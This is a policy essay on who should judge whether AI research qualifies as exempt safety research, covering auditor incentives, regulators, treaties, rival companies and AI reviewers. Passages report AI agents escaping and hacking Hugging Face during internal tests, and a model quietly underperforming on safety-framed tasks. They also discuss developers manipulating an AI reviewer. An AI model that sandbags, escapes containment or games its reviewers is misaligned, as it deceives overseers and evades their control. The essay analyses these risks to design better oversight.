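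Evaluators who act as gatekeepers also hear less from a developer's staff. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic relied on conversations with employees, who will speak more carefully if a casual remark could lead to their team losing access to a new model. A regulator could have one group of evaluators advise the developer and another rule on exemptions, but the second group would then miss much of what the first hears. If the advisers passed it on, employees would soon stop confiding in them too.

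### The experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from environmental audits of industrial plants, mostly textile mills, in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards: auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

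It still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements as a result. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back on these audits or stopped doing them because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They moved 233 of these plants, chosen at random, to a scheme with four changes:

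1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent experts repeated the measurements after a random 20% of visits, usually within about a week. These repeats are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

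The table gives the share of particle readings from chimney smoke that were just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). If auditors reported honestly, the two columns would be similar.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-check readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Reporting became much more honest, but the gap between auditors' readings and back-checks was still 25 percentage points, down from 54. In response, the plants cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers increased government inspections from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues think this is because there were still several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

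The Gujarat result is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients will slant their reports, even if they are qualified and could lose their certificates. It is weaker evidence about which reform to copy, because the treated plants had randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The back-checks are the hardest part to transfer. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later and get a number close to the truth, but a second reviewer of the same research proposal can only give another opinion. Paying reviewers for agreeing with that opinion would reward them for guessing what their colleagues think, which could be worse than paying them a flat fee. But inspectors can recheck some of the facts behind a classification, such as how much compute a project used, and reviewers could earn a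 bonus for getting these right.

Another difference is that many auditors in Gujarat seem to have known their numbers were false or invented, whereas a reviewer who wrongly exempts a mixed project may sincerely believe it qualifies. Better incentives won't make the project less ambiguous, but they can keep reviewers from resolving every doubtful case in the developer's favor.

### Bank examiners and the Illinois law

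According to Infobae, Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the working conditions quite well, since both kinds of examiner sit among the staff and see problems before the public does. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of practice.

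The difference in power matters more than the difference in numbers. American bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't choose its examiners or end their access. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even examiners backed by these powers sometimes fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of its problems but hadn't forced it to fix them in time. The extra inspections in Gujarat also did little good unless someone acted on the problems they found.

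Illinois has come closer than other American states to requiring outside review. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028, the state's new law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with it and have adequate internal controls. California and New York regulate the same companies but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

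The law's rules on independence resemble Apollo's. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still hires and pays the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat had the same basic incentive, because a plant could reward a helpful auditor by hiring it again. The term "financial interest" will also need some interpretation. Free use of a developer's models might count, and so might a consulting firm's partnership with the developer it audits.

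Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to a state agency and the attorney general (Cooley, 2026). But DLA Piper (2026) finds that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. If the redactions covered the reasons for exempting a project, the state might be unable to tell whether the auditor had been too lenient.

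The law could serve as a starting point for a pacing regime because it already requires regular audits by people with expertise in frontier safety. It doesn't require auditors to classify research, so a legislature would have to add a definition of safety research. The legislature should also change who selects and pays the auditor.

### Remedies

*Pooled funding* is probably the easiest improvement. Each developer would pay into a common fund in proportion to its compute, and the fund would pay reviewers a fixed rate whatever they decided. Thirty reviewers at $1 million a year would cost five developers an average of $6 million a year each, which is small by the industry's standards. Koivula and Tlaie describe an old precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. Because the association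 insured the boilers, it had a financial reason to find faults. A fund for AI reviewers would lack that incentive, and if the developers controlled its budget, they could still punish strict reviewers collectively. A regulator should therefore set the contributions, and the fund should also pay for the compute that evaluators now get for free.

*Assignment by a regulator* would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Suppose four evaluators wrongly exempt 4%, 8%, 12% and 16% of capabilities projects. A developer that can choose will pick the one that exempts 16%, while random assignment gives an average rate of 10%. Assignment would also remove the other three evaluators' reason to become more lenient to win business. It would work less well than in Gujarat, where there were hundreds of plants and many auditors. With only a handful of AI developers and evaluators, the same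 evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again, so evaluators would still have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

*Rotation* limits friendships and habits, but the three-year limit in Gujarat didn't prevent false reports, because the next auditor also needed the plant's money. Rotation would help more once a common fund paid the reviewers. It has serious drawbacks in AI, since reviewers need weeks to learn how a developer works, and each newcomer also learns its secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. A team of six could replace two members a year, so that everyone stayed for three years and most of the team always knew the company.

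*Licensing* can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence may discourage dishonest ones. But licensing did little in Gujarat while nobody checked the auditors' reports. Strict requirements could also worsen the shortage of AI evaluators, and a regulator would hesitate to withdraw the licence of the only group able to do the work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models, an idea that grew out of a proposal modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers under federal supervision. If an AI version had no such supervisor, the companies would in effect be licensing their own reviewers.

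*Double review* increases independence most if the second reviewer has different ties. Two alignment researchers with the same funder may share a generous view of alignment research, so an academic who works on chips or programming languages might be a better partner for one of them. ChinaTalk mentions jury duty for AI researchers. Jurors who served for a few weeks would have no future contracts to protect, although many would work for an AI company or hope to. A second team could save time by re-examining only a random fifth of decisions, as in the Gujarat back-checks. Frequent disagreement would show which reviewers or kinds of project needed attention, though it wouldn't establish which decisions were right.

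*Published reasons* make bias easier to see. Along with its rulings, a classifying body could publish the reviewers' interests and its acceptance rates by topic and by company. If it accepted 95% of interpretability projects and 50% of projects on human feedback, the gap might just reflect how much each field overlaps with capabilities research. But if reviewers from interpretability groups accepted far more interpretability projects than other reviewers did, the regulator would have reason to investigate. Reviewers can also leave their real reasons out of the published ones, so the regulator needs to see the full file.

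Appeals protect developers from careless or hostile reviewers, provided that the people who hear them don't share the reviewers' employers or funders. But if only developers who were refused exemptions appeal, reviewers who dislike being overruled will become lenient. To prevent this, the regulator could appoint an advocate with access to the confidential files to appeal against exemptions that look too generous. Reviewers would then risk being overruled for wrongly granting an exemption as well as for wrongly refusing one.

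## Governments, international bodies, rival companies and AI systems as the deciders

Most remedies for biased evaluators need a regulator to assign the reviewers, pay them or hear appeals. A regulator could also classify the research itself, as could an international body, a panel of rival companies or an AI system. Five questions apply to each. Does it know enough to recognise relabelled work? Does it have a stake in the answer? Can it rule within a waiting period of 60 to 90 days? Can it force a developer to open its records and obey the ruling? How much harm could someone do by abusing its power? Third-party evaluators have much of the knowledge needed, but they rely on developers for access and can't compel anyone.

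### Government agencies

The natural American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the Trump administration renamed it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. But it had only about $15 million in 2026, part of it a loan, and IFP considers that too little even for its present tasks. A team of 30 reviewers for the five main developers could cost twice as much.

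The office's current tasks are also a poor fit. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help the United States dominate international standards. These duties to promote American industry abroad would make it awkward for the office to slow the same industry at home.

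Nobody has to follow the office's advice. It seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the Commerce Department restricted exports of the company's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between people with access to the president. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their models before wider release but explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

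The office has little protection from politics either. In April the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments, and a Republican senator wrote to two White House officials about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In the autumn, staff were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Some observers think that being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. That may be true, but the closer relationship would make the office less suitable as a neutral judge.

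Congress could fix some of this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would make the office harder to abolish by writing it into law. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have the office license private auditors, though developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency legal authority to review the most powerful models before release, within 30 days or at most 60. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. A law on safety exemptions would also need a default for missed deadlines. Automatic approval would let a developer win exemptions by submitting more projects than the agency could read, while automatic refusal would let the agency block a project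 without giving a reason. A 60-day review would also use up a 60-day waiting period unless it began while the model was still in training.

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the American office's funding and more than three times its staff. It regularly finds weaknesses in American models, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. It would probably be better placed to classify research, but it has no direct regulatory powers, and most of the companies it would have to judge are abroad. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. A developer that can withhold a finished model can certainly withhold its research plans.

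### Punishing a disfavoured company

Abuse is more dangerous when the decider has legal authority. AI Futures Project points out that a limit on compute applies to every frontier company equally, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. It could do that with rules that depend on an assessor's judgment, because nobody can prove that the judgment was biased. The group is writing about risk assessments, but a ruling on whether a project is safety research depends just as much on judgment.

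Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the worry is realistic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

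Whatever the merits, Anthropic could at least challenge a formal, public decision. An agency that classified research could punish a company more quietly by refusing a few more of its projects. Suppose it accepts 80% of projects from most developers but only 60% from one it dislikes. If that developer had six of its first ten projects accepted, it couldn't show bias, because a fair agency with an 80% acceptance rate would accept six or fewer about 12% of the time. After 30 acceptances out of 50, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But by then the developer might have lost access to several new models during the weeks when access mattered most, and the agency could still reply that the developer's projects were weaker.

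The same discretion could help a favoured company. In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, and its leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. If the force supervised the agency that classifies research, a Pentagon official would help oversee rulings on Anthropic's research while the Pentagon is in litigation with Anthropic.

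### The European Union's research exemption

The European Commission has the legal authority that the American and British offices lack. Since August 2026 it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. But the EU's AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption covers both safety and capabilities research, so no one has to distinguish between them to apply it.

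It is unclear whether the exemption covers dangerous internal tests such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that it does, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The wording supports their argument, since OpenAI never meant to release the research model that was mainly responsible for the break-in.

There are two good replies. The first is that the Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose, to gather data about a system's intended use, and an escape fits that definition poorly. The second is that developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce risks over a model's whole life, which the Commission interprets as starting with the first large stage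 of training. On this reading, the exemption protects experiments but not a model that is on its way to market. A model that a company intends to keep for itself would still fall outside these duties. According to Holland & Knight, about 5% of the escaped agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, so the Commission might have a stronger case over those.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Even if the Commission wins, the Act would be a weak basis for pacing, because a waiting period restricts a developer's internal use of a model, which is where the Act applies least.

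### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already paused some gain-of-function research, with an exemption for protective work. These experiments change a virus to see what makes it more dangerous. Defenders say they help with surveillance and vaccines. AI developers similarly test a model's hacking skills to prepare safeguards. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

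The Department of Health and Human Services set out the procedure for exceptions in *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). A researcher who wanted one contacted the agency that funded the work. Its staff first considered whether the pause covered the experiment. If it did, they asked whether the work was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Projects that seemed to meet this standard went to the head of the agency, who had to make the decision in writing.

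The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Its director later put the number affected at 21, of which ten, or nearly half, received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. All ten concerned influenza or MERS.

That could mean that the original list was too broad or that the agency was too lenient. NIH had the knowledge to judge the projects, but it had also chosen and paid for them, so every refusal implied that it had funded something too dangerous to continue. NIH also wrongly stopped some work, at least at first. WFDD, a public radio station, reported that one influenza researcher's stop-work order covered surveillance of circulating viruses, which the pause was meant to spare. MERS researchers objected that they were losing the chance to develop a small animal model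 during an outbreak. The later exceptions for MERS suggest that officials accepted at least part of this objection.

The pause's narrow scope helped. It applied to three named viruses and excluded computer modelling and work on isolated genes, so officials had to make hard decisions about only a couple of dozen projects. A pacing regime for AI would involve far more. The government also controlled the projects through their funding, whereas AI developers pay for their own research. The process was also slow, and the pause lasted more than three years instead of the 12 months officials had planned.

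In 2017 a new system replaced the pause. The funding agency would refer risky proposals to a review group in its parent department, HHS, which added some independence. But the group has reviewed only four projects, according to HHS. Perhaps few proposals were dangerous enough, or perhaps the funders rarely referred them. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the reviews are confidential. Collins, the NIH director at the time, defended the confidentiality as a way to allow candid criticism.

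The next dispute was over who draws up the list. A 2025 executive order required another pause, and NIH's leadership asked staff at its infectious disease institute to identify projects that might count as dangerous. The staff listed them, then removed those they thought didn't qualify. NIH's deputy director overruled them and ordered the full list paused, according to the agency's statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The leadership called the staff's assessment inappropriate. One could see this as a check on specialists who were protecting their own field, or as a political appointee overriding the people who understood the experiments. A pacing law should specify in advance whether specialists or political appointees make the final decision.

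### A treaty body

The most detailed plan for an international body to decide what counts as safety research is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a long halt. A technical body would run the treaty day to day. Its research controls division, which classifies restricted research, would have a representative from each member country. The executive council above the technical body would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

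Suppose an American company wants to try a new training method that stops coding agents from cheating. If the experiment needs fewer than 10²² operations, about a week on 16 high-end chips, the training run itself needs no approval. Above that, the company may use only techniques on an approved list, which won't yet include a new safety method. The technical body could add the method, but inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to read the code at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The technical body can also make exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the treaty's upper limit on training, but either council member can veto them.

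Because both countries must approve an exemption, a project can be wrongly exempted only if both make the same mistake or both ignore the problem, while either country alone can wrongly refuse one. This suits people who think almost any progress is too dangerous. It would be a serious flaw in a regime meant to let alignment research move quickly, because China could hold up an American safety project for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

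Under the draft, if one country raises a concern, the other must explain itself within five days, which is quick for diplomacy. But unresolved disputes go to the same council that sets policy and oversees the technical body, so there is no independent appeal. Surprise inspections also need the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still rely on its intelligence services.

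Policing research is harder than policing large training runs. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), lists 28 methods, from whistleblower rewards to resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. It cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed no more computing power than eight high-end chips provide, and a cluster that small is practically undetectable. Inspectors could still catch a secret discovery when someone tries to use it, by checking large training runs for undeclared methods. If companies also had to register research plans in advance, an unregistered project would be a clear violation that they couldn't excuse as a misunderstanding. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

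### What the Chemical Weapons Convention does differently

The draft borrows its surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. A similar problem has arisen under that convention, because scientists who develop gas masks, detectors and antidotes need small amounts of nerve agent. The convention therefore permits protective, medical and research work if the types and quantities of chemical are consistent with the purpose.

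The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts quantities and production sites as well as purposes. For the most dangerous chemicals, a country may hold no more than one tonne for all permitted purposes combined. Most production must take place at a single small facility, which the country declares and international inspectors visit. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for medicine or research needs no declaration, but this exemption does not cover protective work. The drafters evidently thought that a weapons programme would be most likely to describe its work as "protection".

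A cap on exempt compute limits the damage from a false exemption. A pacing regime could let each developer use a new model for safety research during the waiting period, but only with up to, say, 2% of its compute. A developer that relabelled all its other work as safety research would gain at most that 2%. Inspectors could check the total without judging every project, and researchers would have a reason to save the allowance for their best ideas.

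The comparison fails because a kilogram of nerve agent can do only so much harm, while one small experiment might find a better way to train every later model. If half of important innovations need only a few chips, a cap low enough to prevent them would also prevent most safety research. Caps would work better against large training runs relabelled as safety research than against discoveries relabelled the same way.

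Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member country. Only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop the inspection, so the suspected country can't block it alone. Yet Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. American law even lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, regardless of the treaty. A power that is strong on paper may be of little use if governments fear the consequences of using it.

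### When the parties are the United States and China

Rival countries would not accept each other's word about a project's purpose. To prove that a study of hacking is defensive, a developer would have to show its plans to inspectors from the country it is defending against. A purpose test is therefore much less useful between rivals than within one country. Rivals could more easily agree on things that both sides can check, such as total compute, a list of approved methods or the age of a model.

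AI Futures Project expects that the United States and China would have more trouble settling on auditors than the American government would alone, and that they might demand more access. But it also sees advantages in an agreement. Slowing down alone might gain the United States a year or so before China catches up, while an agreement could gain years or even decades, leaving time to start with crude rules and improve them. Leaks would also matter less to the United States if China were bound by the same limits, so inspectors could see more.

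### Rival companies

A developer's competitors understand its research better than any other outsiders do. An engineer at Google could probably tell within a day whether an OpenAI project on "reward hacking" was mostly ordinary training for coding agents. AI Futures Project lists representatives of other companies among its possible auditors.

Rival companies would have the strongest motives to decide badly, because under a waiting period every refusal slows a competitor. Over time, they might instead accept each other's doubtful projects, since each has some of its own. Either way, their decisions would depend on commercial strategy. The reviewers would also learn what their rivals were working on and could use it in their own research.

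American antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some of these, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal in themselves, without weighing their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A joint promise to slow down looks like a restriction of output, but a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable has a much better chance of being lawful. Existing legal protection for joint research only partly covers pacing.

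A panel of rivals with power over each other's projects would be closer to the first kind of agreement, and a good safety reason might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

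*Allied Tube* (1988) is an even closer parallel. A private association wrote the electrical safety code that most American states adopted, and a maker of plastic conduit asked it to approve the product. Steel conduit producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel producers had some genuine safety arguments, but they also had a financial interest in the outcome, and the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability.

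Governments can reduce the legal risk by passing an exemption or by making the decisions themselves with companies as advisers. For example, experts from rival companies could answer an agency's technical questions about a method without being told which company had proposed it, though with so few frontier developers they would often guess correctly.

### AI systems

AI reviewers could solve the caseload problem. Many copies of a model could read all the code, logs and messages in a day or two, while a small team of people would need weeks. They could also keep secrets better than people because, as AI Futures Project notes, developers can shut down an AI system and wipe its memory after an audit. Anthropic might even let an AI reviewer see the model architecture that it usually keeps from METR, if the reviewer could share only its verdict outside the company. Scher proposes a similar arrangement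 for treaties, in which an AI system would screen all code at high-risk companies and report only findings about compliance.

He also sees two difficulties. Outsiders have to verify that the right review takes place every time, on the real code. And the reviewer has to be competent, resistant to manipulation and not secretly working against the regime. The last condition could plausibly fail, because OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work, without saying so, on some tasks framed as safety research. A reviewer that treats work differently when it is called safety research would be bad at judging whether it should be called that.

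The regulator could test for some of this by giving the reviewer the same project twice, once with the developer's description and once with only the code and data. If the verdict changed, a person would look at the case. The regulator could also mix in old projects whose outcome it already knows.

Developers would also try to manipulate the AI reviewer. If they can get a copy, they can rewrite an application in private until it passes. If each version of a relabelled project has an independent 10% chance of fooling the reviewer, the chance that at least one of 20 versions succeeds is 88%. The regulator should therefore keep the exact model and its instructions secret, limit resubmissions and rely on records that the developer can't easily rewrite.

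The hardest problem with AI systems as deciders is independence, because the best models come from the companies under review. Claude might favour Anthropic even if nobody intended it, and OpenAI would object to being judged by a competitor's model. Several models from different companies could review each project, but they might share blind spots because developers train them in similar ways. An AI system also has no legal authority of its own, so someone has to sign the refusal and defend it in court. For now, AI systems look more useful for sorting cases and flagging suspicious ones than for making the decisions.

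### Dividing the work

Each candidate lacks something that another could supply.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Legal authority | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | Fair, if well funded | From developers, not from politicians | Moderate | Strong, if a law grants it | Weak without courts |
| Treaty body | Fair | Depends on rival governments | Slow when they disagree | Strong on paper | A veto can block good work |
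| Rival companies | Excellent | Very poor | Fast | None, and antitrust risk | Poor |
| AI systems | Good and improving | Doubtful | Very fast | None | Uncertain |
| Third-party evaluators | Good | Mixed | Moderate | None | Moderate |

A regime could therefore give the jobs to different bodies. For a project that needs a new model during a 90-day waiting period, the procedure might look like this:

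1. A legislature defines safety research and states the aim of the exemption. An agency keeps the list of exempt subjects up to date, in public and for all developers at once.
2. AI systems read the register of all research, along with code and logs. They flag projects that need a closer look, including some for which nobody has requested an exemption.
3. Evaluators whom the agency has assigned examine the applications and make a recommendation within ten days.
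4. The agency has three days to accept the recommendation or overrule it with written reasons. If it does nothing, the recommendation stands.
5. An appeals panel, perhaps a judge and two researchers with security clearance, rules within another seven days. The developer can appeal against a refusal, and a public advocate against an exemption.

The whole process takes 20 days, which is too long for Anthropic's 14-day wait unless the review starts before training ends, but would leave most of a 90-day period for the research. The deadline for appeals is essential because a ruling as late as the whaling judgment would come long after the research was finished.

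This division would make it harder for a hostile government to punish one company. Any change to the definition would apply to every developer, and to overrule the evaluators, the government would have to give reasons to a panel it doesn't control. It could still appoint friendly judges to the panel or cut the evaluators' funding, so panel members should have long fixed terms, and the evaluators should get their funding from a levy rather than an annual budget.

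Dividing the decision among several bodies has its own problems. Evaluators who apply a vague definition hundreds of times will in practice decide what it means, so the agency should read their rulings and correct the definition when it disagrees. Each body can also blame the others for a bad decision. A second body achieves little if the first decides which cases it sees, as happened with the review group for gain-of-function research. The AI systems in this procedure therefore read the whole register, not just the applications.

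An emergency power would also be useful. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A national agency could have a similar power to suspend an exemption when a project turns out to be dangerous, and the appeals panel could review the suspension within days.

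The United States and China could each run such a system at home without reading the other's research plans. Each country's inspectors would check how much compute the other had exempted in total, and whether its large training runs used undeclared methods.
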